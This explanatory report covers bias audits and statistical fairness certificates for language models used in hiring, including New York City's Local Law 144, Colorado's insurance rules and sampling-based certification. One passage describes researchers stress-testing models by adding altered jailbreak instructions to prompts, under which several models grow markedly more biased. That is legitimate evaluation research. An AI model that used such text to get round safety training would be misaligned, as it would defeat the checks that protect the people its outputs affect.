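# Bias audits and certified fairness guarantees in the regulation of high-stakes language models

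## What bias audits and fairness certificates are

A bias audit tests a system's outputs or decisions for differences between demographic groups and reports the results to someone outside the team that built the system. A fairness certificate is a mathematical statement that a defined fairness property holds for a defined set of inputs, either with certainty or with a stated confidence. Employers, lenders, insurers and hospitals now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to help decide whom to interview, lend to, insure or treat. Regulators may receive either an audit or a certificate as evidence of whether those decisions discriminate.

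An employer might get 2,000 applications for one job, use a language model to score each CV from 0 to 100, and interview everyone who scores 70 or more. If a regulator asks for proof that this procedure does not discriminate, what counts as proof depends on what the law forbids. US law, which supplies most of the field's vocabulary, prohibits two kinds of discrimination, and a system can comply with one prohibition and still violate the other.

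### Two doctrines

Disparate treatment is the legal doctrine against treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. The employer would violate it if the model marked a CV down for having a woman's name. Disparate impact is the doctrine against neutral practices that burden a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. If the model gives higher scores for unbroken employment, and a larger share of the women than of the men have taken time out to raise children, fewer women will reach 70 even though the model treats every gap in a CV alike.

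Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues note in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) that disparate treatment rules are usually read to mean that an algorithm should not take race or sex as a direct input. The developer of an older model could comply by deleting a column from a table. In a CV, such information is carried in the text itself, through a name, a women's college or a mosque's youth club. Zollo and colleagues think existing disparate impact law applies directly where a model such as GPT-4 screens CVs and decides who gets an interview.

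*DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, a briefing by the law firm Hinckley Allen, sets out the three steps of a disparate-impact claim. First, the plaintiff shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact. A count of who was selected is relevant only to the first step. It doesn't show whether the CV scores predict good work, or whether a different prompt would have picked equally good people with a smaller gap between groups.

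### Comparing outcomes

An auditor tests for disparate impact by comparing outcomes across groups. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get the favourable result, here an interview. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule is a US rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), enforces employment discrimination law. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity large enough to meet the legal threshold for scrutiny (EEOC, 2024).

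A ratio by itself takes no account of how many people it rests on. Auditors therefore add a two-sample z-test, which measures the gap against the gaps that chance alone would produce. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the standard formula. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate of both groups pooled together:

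z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

The usual cut-off is a z of 1.96 in either direction. If the two groups had the same chance of selection, z would fall beyond it about one time in twenty.

If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women get interviews, the selection rates are 0.60 and 0.45, and the impact ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The pooled rate is 105 out of 200, or 0.525. The denominator of the z formula is about 0.071, so z is 0.15 divided by 0.071, or about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide only about three times in a hundred. If the pool were instead 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the rates and the ratio would be the same, but the denominator would rise to about 0.158 and z would fall to about 0.95. Chance alone would then produce a gap at least that wide about one time in three. If one more woman and one fewer man in this smaller pool got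 interviews, the ratio would rise to 0.91.

At the usual 95% confidence level, the smaller sample is consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about 46 percentage points against women to about 16 points in their favour, so it proves neither discrimination nor fairness.

The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines works through a similar case. An employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. If one job had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these numbers, though a lower rate that persisted over time would count as adverse impact. They still put the ratio first, because with few selections even a large real difference will often fail a significance test.

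A procedure can have adverse impact even if its ratio of pass rates is above 0.8. In another of the EEOC's illustrations, an arrest-record check disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is 0.94. The ratio is close to 1 whenever nearly everyone in both groups passes, even if one group fails much more often. The agencies would still find adverse impact here, because the sample is national and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to fail.

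Software developers have often given the four-fifths rule more legal weight than it has. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes computer scientists and practitioners using it to measure a tool's compliance with anti-discrimination law, although the agencies expressly declined to make it a legal definition. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that monitored federal contractors, treated a ratio under 0.8 as an initial indicator in its 2019 guidance, *Employee Selection Procedures*, and generally wanted statistical and practical significance as well before it pursued a case. It used the z-test, with a cut-off of 2.0, for pools of 30 or more. For smaller pools it used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly instead of approximating it as the z-test does.

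The auditor also has to choose which applicants to count together, and that choice can determine the result. Bommasani and colleagues obtained about 4.2 million applications that the hiring vendor pymetrics had screened between 2018 and 2022, based on how applicants played online games. Across the whole data set, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found nothing to prompt scrutiny. But US guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136, or 17.6%, showed adverse impact against them, and 10.6% still did after a correction for the false positives that come from running so many tests.

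The Guidelines may not last. The Justice Department called them unconstitutional in an opinion of 9 June 2026, as Hinckley Allen report, and former agency leaders issued a rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins wrote in 2026 that the EEOC planned to issue a final rescission that November, effective January 2027, but in early December there was still no sign of the final rule. Disparate-impact liability would survive rescission because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. The EEOC has mostly stopped enforcing it. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a memorandum directing the agency's offices to close every disparate-impact investigation by 30 September 2025.

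### Changing only the name

Auditors look for disparate treatment with a matched-pair test. The auditor copies a CV, changes only the demographic signal, usually the name (from Greg to Jamal, for example), and runs both versions through the system. The auditor repeats this with hundreds of CVs and averages the differences in score. Since nothing else varies within a pair, a consistent gap must come from that change.

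Researchers also call this a counterfactual or correspondence test. The second term comes from studies in which social scientists sent fictitious applications to real employers. The largest that Bommasani and colleagues cite involved 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms. The test is much easier to run on a language model, because nobody has to deceive an employer or wait for a reply.

The name-swap design holds constant everything in which the groups might really differ, so it cannot detect disparate impact. The pymetrics algorithms, for example, showed adverse impact even though they worked from game play, which contained no names to swap. Comparing selection rates can in turn miss disparate treatment, because a model that marks down women's names could still select women and men at equal rates if the women in the pool had stronger CVs. A regulator concerned with both disparate treatment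 and disparate impact therefore needs both tests.

### Audits, certificates and conformity assessments

Either of these tests counts as a bias audit when its results are reported to an outsider. The audit provides direct evidence about the cases the auditor examined, and any wider conclusion depends on how well those cases represent the rest.

A fairness certificate covers every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For the employer's system, it might state that swapping one name on a fixed list for another changes the score of any CV of up to two pages by at most two points. A weaker, statistical version might state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such swaps move a CV across the cutoff of 70. A certificate's specification defines the exact property, inputs and bias measure it covers, and the guarantee applies only within that specification. The employer's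 certificate would not cover a name missing from the list or a three-page CV. It also would not limit differences in selection rates, so a model could satisfy it and still pass far fewer women than men.

A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets legal requirements before it is sold or used. The EU AI Act relies on this procedure for high-risk systems. The assessment can cover training data, documentation and arrangements for human oversight as well as test results, with an audit or a certificate as one part of the evidence.

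### What a language model changes

The pymetrics models were typical of the older kind of scoring system. Each turned a fixed set of measurements into a number between 0 and 1 and recommended the applicant if the number was above 0.5. The same input always gave the same output, so Bommasani and colleagues could run applicants' stored game data through the models for jobs those applicants had never applied to and see whether they would have been recommended.

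A language model can also produce a score, but it normally produces free text. If the employer drops the scores and has the model write a one-paragraph summary of each CV for a recruiter to read, the model selects nobody, so it has no selection rate to measure. Any bias would lie in what the summaries emphasize or omit, and would affect the applicant only through the recruiter's judgement. Zollo and colleagues consider this lack of a direct link between output and decision one of the main obstacles to applying disparate-impact law to such systems.

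They also point out that small changes in test conditions can alter the measured bias, and that users can change a model's behaviour after release, for instance by adjusting the settings that control how randomly it picks words. In the CV case, the prompt also matters. "Score this CV for a sales job" and "Would you interview this person?" are different procedures even with the same model, so an audit of one is weak evidence about the other.

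Responsibility is split between the provider, which builds or supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. That split is older than language models, but pymetrics trained a separate model for each client, on data from at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role, whereas the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know that anyone is hiring with it. US civil rights law has traditionally held the deployer liable, though Zollo and colleagues note recent cases that may make developers liable too. A deployer cannot simply rely on the provider's assurances. OFCCP did not accept a seller's claim that a test was "validated" or "EEO compliant" as evidence of its validity. If a test had adverse impact, contractors had to validate it at their own facilities, unless they could borrow a validity study of similar jobs.

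### What a result can do in law

The same audit report can have very different consequences, depending on the legal effect that a statute or regulator gives it.

- It can be a condition of use, so that the employer may not run the system without a current audit, as under New York City's law on automated hiring tools.
- It can open a safe harbour, a rule that protects a party from liability if it meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. Ogletree Deakins describe the Guidelines' standards for validation, which means showing that a selection procedure is related to the job, as a safe harbour for employers.
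- It can create a rebuttable presumption, a rule that treats something as shown until the other side proves otherwise. Under the Guidelines, adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure or can otherwise justify it. A law could also run the presumption the other way and treat a passed audit as proof of fairness until a rejected applicant disproves it.
- It can serve as evidence in a dispute, for a court or agency to weigh with everything else. Missing figures can count as well: the EEOC text lets agencies infer adverse impact where an employer has kept no data and employs too few of the group for its labour market.
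- It can be a matter of public disclosure only, which leaves applicants, journalists and rival firms to draw their own conclusions.

A mistaken pass does most harm under a safe harbour, where it can defeat the claim of someone who really did suffer discrimination.

There are four positions on what the law should require. Supporters of mandatory independent audits want deployers to have an outsider test their systems for differences between groups and to publish the results. Supporters of formal guarantees want a mathematical certificate for high-stakes uses, because tests can cover only a sample of the inputs a system will receive. A third group wants regulators to assess the whole system and how an organisation manages it, from the training data to human review and monitoring. Opponents of outcome testing want the law to forbid unequal treatment but not unequal results, because they think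 a duty to measure group outcomes pushes employers to balance their selections by race and sex.

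## The case for mandatory independent audits

Supporters of mandatory audits first point out that rejected applicants can see little of how they were screened. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in its 2022 fiscal year, according to a comment it filed on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, a rulemaking page of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. If screening software at an employer of that size passed one group at half the rate of another, no applicant could tell from a single rejection. The employer has everyone's results, but it usually leases the software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to New York City's audit law, reports that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the model's inner workings or training data.

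Employers also have a reason not to test for bias, because one that calculates an impact ratio of 0.6 has created evidence a plaintiff could use. *Null Compliance* calls this deliberate ignorance and compares it with the way polluting firms evade environmental monitoring. If audits were voluntary, the firms that expected good results would be most likely to publish them. A legal duty makes the others test too, and supporters want the auditor to have no stake in the result.

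Publishing audit results is meant to pressure employers and vendors to reduce bias. Applicants can avoid an employer whose tool has a poor impact ratio, and a company choosing between two tools can buy the one with the smaller gap between groups. A rejected applicant's lawyer can use the figures for the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The research institute Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* described the city's law as a duty to account openly for how these systems treat actual applicants.

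Software is also easier to audit than the recruiter it replaces. One commenter on the city's draft rules, who feared that the law would discourage better hiring tools, complained that a recruiter who skims a CV for ten seconds keeps no record of why the applicant failed. A tool that scores every CV leaves a record, and supporters of mandatory audits think outsiders should be able to inspect it.

### What Local Law 144 requires

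New York City was the first jurisdiction to turn this argument into a legal duty for commercial software. The New York City Council passed *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law forbids employers and employment agencies to screen candidates in the city with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website.

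The law covers tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement. The law therefore doesn't apply to an employer that gives a language model's score 40% of the weight, a recruiter's reading 40% and a work sample 20%, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule the other two. It would apply if the employer shifted one percentage point from the recruiter's reading to the score.

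A language model that writes a paragraph about each CV, with no rating or recommendation, may also not be covered, because the rule defines a simplified output as a prediction or classification. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of frequently asked questions, also excludes software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply, since those people have not yet applied for a specific job. The job must also be linked to an office in the city.

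The auditor must be able to exercise impartial judgement. An auditor is disqualified if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the provider during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, so the city has no equivalent of the licensing that governs financial auditors. The provider may arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that it is done.

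For a tool that selects people or sorts them into groups, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. These rows come from a worked example in DCWP's rule for a tool that screens CVs.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
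| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The combined categories can expose a gap that the separate ones understate, as they do here for Black men. The only ratio below 0.8 in the example is for a group of 17 Native American women, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The ratio for Black applicants looks safe at 0.84, but the z-test from the previous section gives about 2.6 for the gap between Black and white applicants, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. The city doesn't require that test, but a reader who knows the formula can run it because the employer must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group.

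An auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the summary must give the reason and the group's size and rate. The limit depends on the group's share of the data, not on how many people are in it. In a second worked example, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to include four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they make up 2.4% of the data. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people.

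For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who score above that median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest rate of any group. This method is convenient when employers' cut-offs are unknown, but it can miss disparities at the cut-offs they use. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer that interviews everyone scoring 70 or more. The median is 55, and half the men and half the women score above it, so the published ratio is 1.00. If 200 of the men but only 100 of the women reach 70, women get interviews at half the rate of men. Before the rule was final, the auditing company Holistic AI warned the city that the metric could also be misleading when scores cluster around two separate values.

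The auditor must normally use historical data, meaning results from real applicants. Several employers may pool their results, and each may rely on the joint audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP says the employers need not have been hiring for the same kind of job, although the pymetrics data showed how much pooling across jobs can hide. Pooling across employers can hide just as much. An employer that selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women has an impact ratio of 0.50. If it adds those results to a pool in which other employers selected half of 5,000 men and half of 5,000 women, it can publish a ratio of 0.99.

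An audit can use test data, meaning any data other than historical data, only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. An employer about to start using a tool can therefore use test data, but one with three years of adequate records can't. DCWP has not defined "statistically significant" and leaves the decision to the auditor. It also sets no standard for the test data, except that the summary must explain where the data came from.

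Auditors are not allowed to guess applicants' race or sex from names or other clues. Applicants who don't state them go into an "unknown" category. The summary must report how many people are in this category, but the ratios exclude them, and the rule doesn't limit how many there can be. *Null Compliance* and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on what auditors need for their work, both emphasize how much the city left unspecified. The second paper lists, among other gaps, how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

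An audit expires after a year, even if the tool hasn't changed. The employer must keep the summary on the website until six months after it last uses the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Under the statute, the notice must allow candidates to request another selection process, but under DCWP's rule the employer doesn't have to provide one.

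Penalties run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) reported that DCWP's penalty schedule starts at $375. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and notes that a discrimination suit can cost far more.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. DCWP tells employers that the law doesn't require them to stop using a tool or take any other particular action after a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. In the city's example with 168 applicants, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores "culture fit". To use such a tool, an employer must have it audited and disclose the results, but it could publish that figure and comply in full.

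### What employers and the city did

*Null Compliance* reports the first large check on compliance, carried out a few months after enforcement began. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audit reports and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings. The search covered 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of 511, most of which had hired recent Cornell graduates, so the results lean towards professional jobs.

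Eighteen of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice. The students couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. But they also struggled to find what was on the websites, and fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audit reports actually were.

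The study can't establish that the five per cent figure reflects widespread lawbreaking. An employer with no report may use no automated tool, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs but kept them elsewhere.

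The same uncertainty undermines the study's most reassuring result, that nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. Suppose 40 of 100 employers have a ratio below 0.8, and only one of them publishes it, while 12 of the other 60 publish theirs. Twelve of the 13 published reports would then look good, although 40 of the 100 tools would need scrutiny. Employers could publish selectively because they decided for themselves whether the law applied, and they had a reason to, since no federal body had promised to protect a company that published a low ratio.

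The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, next examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The auditors tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline. Three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Helpline staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

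DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, though accounts differ on what these were. Hoodline describes them as cases of non-compliance among the companies, and DLA Piper calls them issues. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the fullest account, describes potential violations of requirements on audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. One company could account for several, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law. The 32 came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing.

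DCWP's reviewers had not used the agency's enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, had already explained part of the difficulty to the City Council. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she said that DCWP was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and took an "education-first approach".

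In its response to the Comptroller, DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, technical help in reviewing audits and checks on whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. It is still unclear how many of the 17 were real violations.

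Sam Levine, formerly the head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in January 2026. The cases in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), published that April, concerned couriers' pay and employment agencies that charged job-seekers illegal fees. None involved a hiring algorithm. In May a council member introduced a bill to create an AI oversight office inside DCWP, which would take complaints and recommend enforcement. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but leaves Local Law 144 unchanged.

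By October, Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing the city's existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. A November 2026 client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, *Don’t Try This in New York City*, describes DCWP's larger budget, additional staff and new research and analytics division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. DCWP now looks much better able to enforce the law, but it has not yet shown publicly that it will use that capacity on bias audits.

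### Colorado's attempt to specify the test

Colorado set out to have its regulator specify much more than New York, which prescribed the calculations and left most other choices to auditors and employers. A 2021 Colorado law, SB 21-169, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. The protected traits include race, religion, sex, sexual orientation and disability, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance adopted its first regulation, on how life insurers should govern these systems. Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) describes a second regulation, on testing, which the division published in draft within a week of adopting the first.

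The testing draft, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, went well beyond New York's rule. It had separate tests for application approvals and for premiums, so an insurer that accepted two groups equally often but charged one of them more would still have to run the second test. It also had a test for the individual variables in a model. Another section covered estimating applicants' race and ethnicity, which New York forbids. Estimation introduces errors, but it lets an insurer with no record of its applicants' race run the tests, whereas a New York employer without such records has to use other employers' data or test data.

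Colorado has had trouble adopting its draft testing rules. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the draft's aim but wanted the Division to think further about its design. More than a year after the draft came out, life insurers were due to describe their testing in annual reports and asked the Division what to write, since there was no official test. The Division responded with *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004*, confirming that it had not yet adopted the rules.

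In 2025 the Colorado Division of Insurance proposed extending its governance regulation to health and private car insurers, according to Werner's *Ensuring Fair Play* (2024, later updated). The Division's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to correct unfair discrimination by race "if detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division", but there was no sign of a final testing rule by early December 2026. The framework also requires insurers to look only for racial discrimination, although the statute protects many other traits.

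Colorado's experience therefore can't show whether a test specified by the regulator works better in practice, but it does suggest that specifying one can cause long delays. New York's simple ratios were in force 19 months after the Council passed the law, while Colorado's more searching test was still not in place more than five years after its statute.

### How much of the failure was enforcement

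Supporters of mandatory audits reply that New York tried them with a narrow scope and a passive regulator, so its record is weak evidence about auditing itself. Much of the evidence fits this argument. Employers could avoid the law by changing how much weight they gave a score, and 23 of the 26 that answered the survey said it did not apply to them. DCWP waited for complaints, but applicants had little means of complaining because they couldn't know whether a tool was in scope and the helpline misrouted most of the test calls.

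The law may not have forced the agency to be passive. *Null Compliance* says the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare. The statute partly supports the auditors, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation without requiring a complaint first.

But all 32 companies in the Comptroller's review had published audits, and those audits still had apparent faults in method and independence. Scope can't explain these faults, though better enforcement might correct them. Here the supporters have a fair point, since the Comptroller's staff could find the faults only because the law made employers publish their audits. Outsiders could check the disclosures, even though the agency checked them badly.

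Even perfect enforcement of Local Law 144 wouldn't change the calculations it requires. An employer could still publish a pooled ratio that concealed its own ratio, or a scoring ratio that didn't reflect the cut-off it used. The law doesn't require a matched-pair test, so a compliant audit need not look for disparate treatment. It doesn't require any test for age either. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants, and an audit that did only what the law requires would not have tested for this.

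Some of these problems are easy to fix. A law could require every large employer to declare which hiring tools it uses and explain why it hasn't audited any of them that remain unaudited. If the declarations and audits went into a public register, researchers could calculate what share of the declared tools had been audited. The rules could also require separate ratios for each employer, calculated at the cut-off it actually uses. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), auditors who want other cities and states to pass similar laws, also say that the data requirements, the choice of demographic groups and the metrics need attention.

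An honest employer with a bad impact ratio has to publish evidence against itself. A safe harbour would make employers less afraid to publish, but it would hurt applicants with good claims. Without one, employers will keep looking for ways to fall outside the law, including a return to human screening, for which no law requires a published impact ratio. An applicant who sees a ratio of 0.75 for a tool cannot tell whether the recruiters it replaced would have done better or worse.

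The supporters' reply is plausible, but New York hasn't tested it. Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. To find out, researchers would need selection rates from before July 2023 and from the employers that have published nothing.

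## The case for formal fairness guarantees

Even a bias audit that fully complies with New York's rules covers only the applicants or test cases in its data. Supporters of formal guarantees think this is too little for a language model, which accepts almost any text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (Chen, Ladner and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, allows about 10⁹⁰ different passages of 20 tokens. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a CV is far longer than 20 tokens.

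Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, object to benchmarks, the fixed lists of test questions that developers use to compare models. Benchmarks cover few inputs, and their questions may have been in a model's training data, in which case a good score partly reflects memorization. Even a score of 99% doesn't guarantee anything about inputs that aren't on the list. Searching for prompts that make a model misbehave doesn't solve this, because a handful of bad replies can't show how often such replies occur.

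Supporters want certificates to fill this gap because a certificate applies to its whole specification, not just the inputs tested. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates as evidence under the EU AI Act, adds that a certificate is falsifiable because another tester can repeat the sampling and confirm or overturn it. A document describing how a company manages bias can't be checked this way.

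### Certifying by random sampling

Statistical certification estimates how a model behaves across a large set of prompts by testing a random sample, much as a pollster estimates a country's views from a thousand people. In both cases, the sample size needed hardly depends on the size of the whole population. Chaudhary and colleagues built LLMCert-B, the first framework to apply this method to bias between matched prompts. Testers only have to send prompts and read the replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models whose internals are secret.

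The specification starts from sets of matched prompts, which differ only in a demographic term such as "man" or "woman". A rule for drawing these sets at random defines the inputs that the certificate covers. A bias detector, usually another program, then checks the model's replies to each set and outputs 0 if it finds no bias. The specification leaves out prompts for which the trait matters to a good answer, such as a request for advice on becoming a parent. If Δ stands for the rule for drawing sets, L for the model and D for the detector, the certified quantity is

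C = Pr[ D(L(P₁), …, L(Pₛ)) = 0 ], where the set P₁, …, Pₛ comes from Δ

In words, C is the chance that the detector finds no bias in the model's replies to a randomly drawn set.

Nobody can calculate C exactly, because that would mean trying every set the rule can produce. The tester draws n sets independently, counts the number k that pass, and computes an interval for C using the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934 and bounds an unknown probability. At 95% confidence, the lower bound is the value of C at which k or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper bound is the value at which k or fewer would. Whatever the true value of C, the interval contains it at least 95% of the time.

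For their main experiments, Chaudhary and colleagues took 250 unfinished sentences about occupations from BOLD, a public data set, and had models complete each one for a man and for a woman. They also took all 48 stereotype statements from DecodingTrust, another public benchmark, and checked whether models agreed with a statement about Black people but not about white people, or the reverse. Each certificate covered one sentence or statement, with randomly drawn text placed in front of it. Some of this text was random strings of tokens, and the rest was altered versions of known instructions for getting round a model's safety training. Every certificate used 50 draws and a 95% confidence level, and took a minute or two to produce.

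These are the results for the BOLD sentences. Each range gives the average lower and upper bounds over the 250 certificates.

| Model | Unbiased with no added text | Bounds with random strings | Bounds with altered instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93–1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.80–0.96 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.44–0.67 |
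| Mistral 7B | 100.0% | 0.92–1.00 | 0.22–0.42 |

The table shows that testing models with no added text can be misleading, since all five look almost perfect under that condition. GPT-4 also scored 99.9% when the researchers added one of the known instructions unaltered, so a tester who relied on that test would have missed the problem too. The results differed on DecodingTrust, where GPT-4's bounds were 0.93 to 1.00 with the altered instructions, while those of Vicuna 13B, an open model, fell to between 0.71 and 0.92 with only random strings added.

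This supports the complaint about narrow benchmarks, but the weakness in GPT-4 was found mainly because the range of prompts was wider. An ordinary test that used the same altered instructions would have found it too. The interval adds a margin of error, and the random draws allow a conclusion about other texts of the same kind, but not about other sentences, since each certificate covers only one. That sentence comes from a public list that the model may well have seen in training.

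The results also have little direct bearing on hiring. An employer has no reason to put text designed to defeat safety training in front of a CV, and the models completed sentences rather than choosing between applicants. Refusals counted as unbiased, which accounts for some of GPT-4 and Claude's good results. All these models are now old. LLMCert-B is more useful to a regulator as a method than for these results, because anyone can replace the sentences, the added text and the detector with their own.

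### How many tests a guarantee needs

If every one of n tests passes, the lower bound has a simple formula. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give it as

lower bound = (α/2)^(1/n)

where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. With 50 passes out of 50, the bound is 0.025^(1/50), or about 0.93. This is the best result that LLMCert-B's design allows, which is why so many of the ranges above begin at 0.92 or 0.93. A model that was never biased would get the same certificate as one that was biased in 1% of cases and happened to pass all 50 tests.

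A bound of 0.99 takes 368 tests without a failure, since 0.025^(1/368) is just over 0.99. A bound of 0.999 takes 3,688. If one test fails, the number needed for 0.99 rises to 555. The tester has to set the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the bound reaches 0.99 will certify too many bad models.

These are small numbers for a language model. For the employer with 2,000 applicants and a cut-off score of 70, a tester could draw 368 CVs at random from past applications, swap the name on each for one drawn at random from a fixed list, and check whether any swap moves a score across the cut-off. If none does, the tester can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such swaps would change the decision. The test only compares pairs of decisions, so it doesn't need a detector to judge whether a passage of text is biased. Any large employer could easily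 run this kind of matched-pair test on a model that gives scores.

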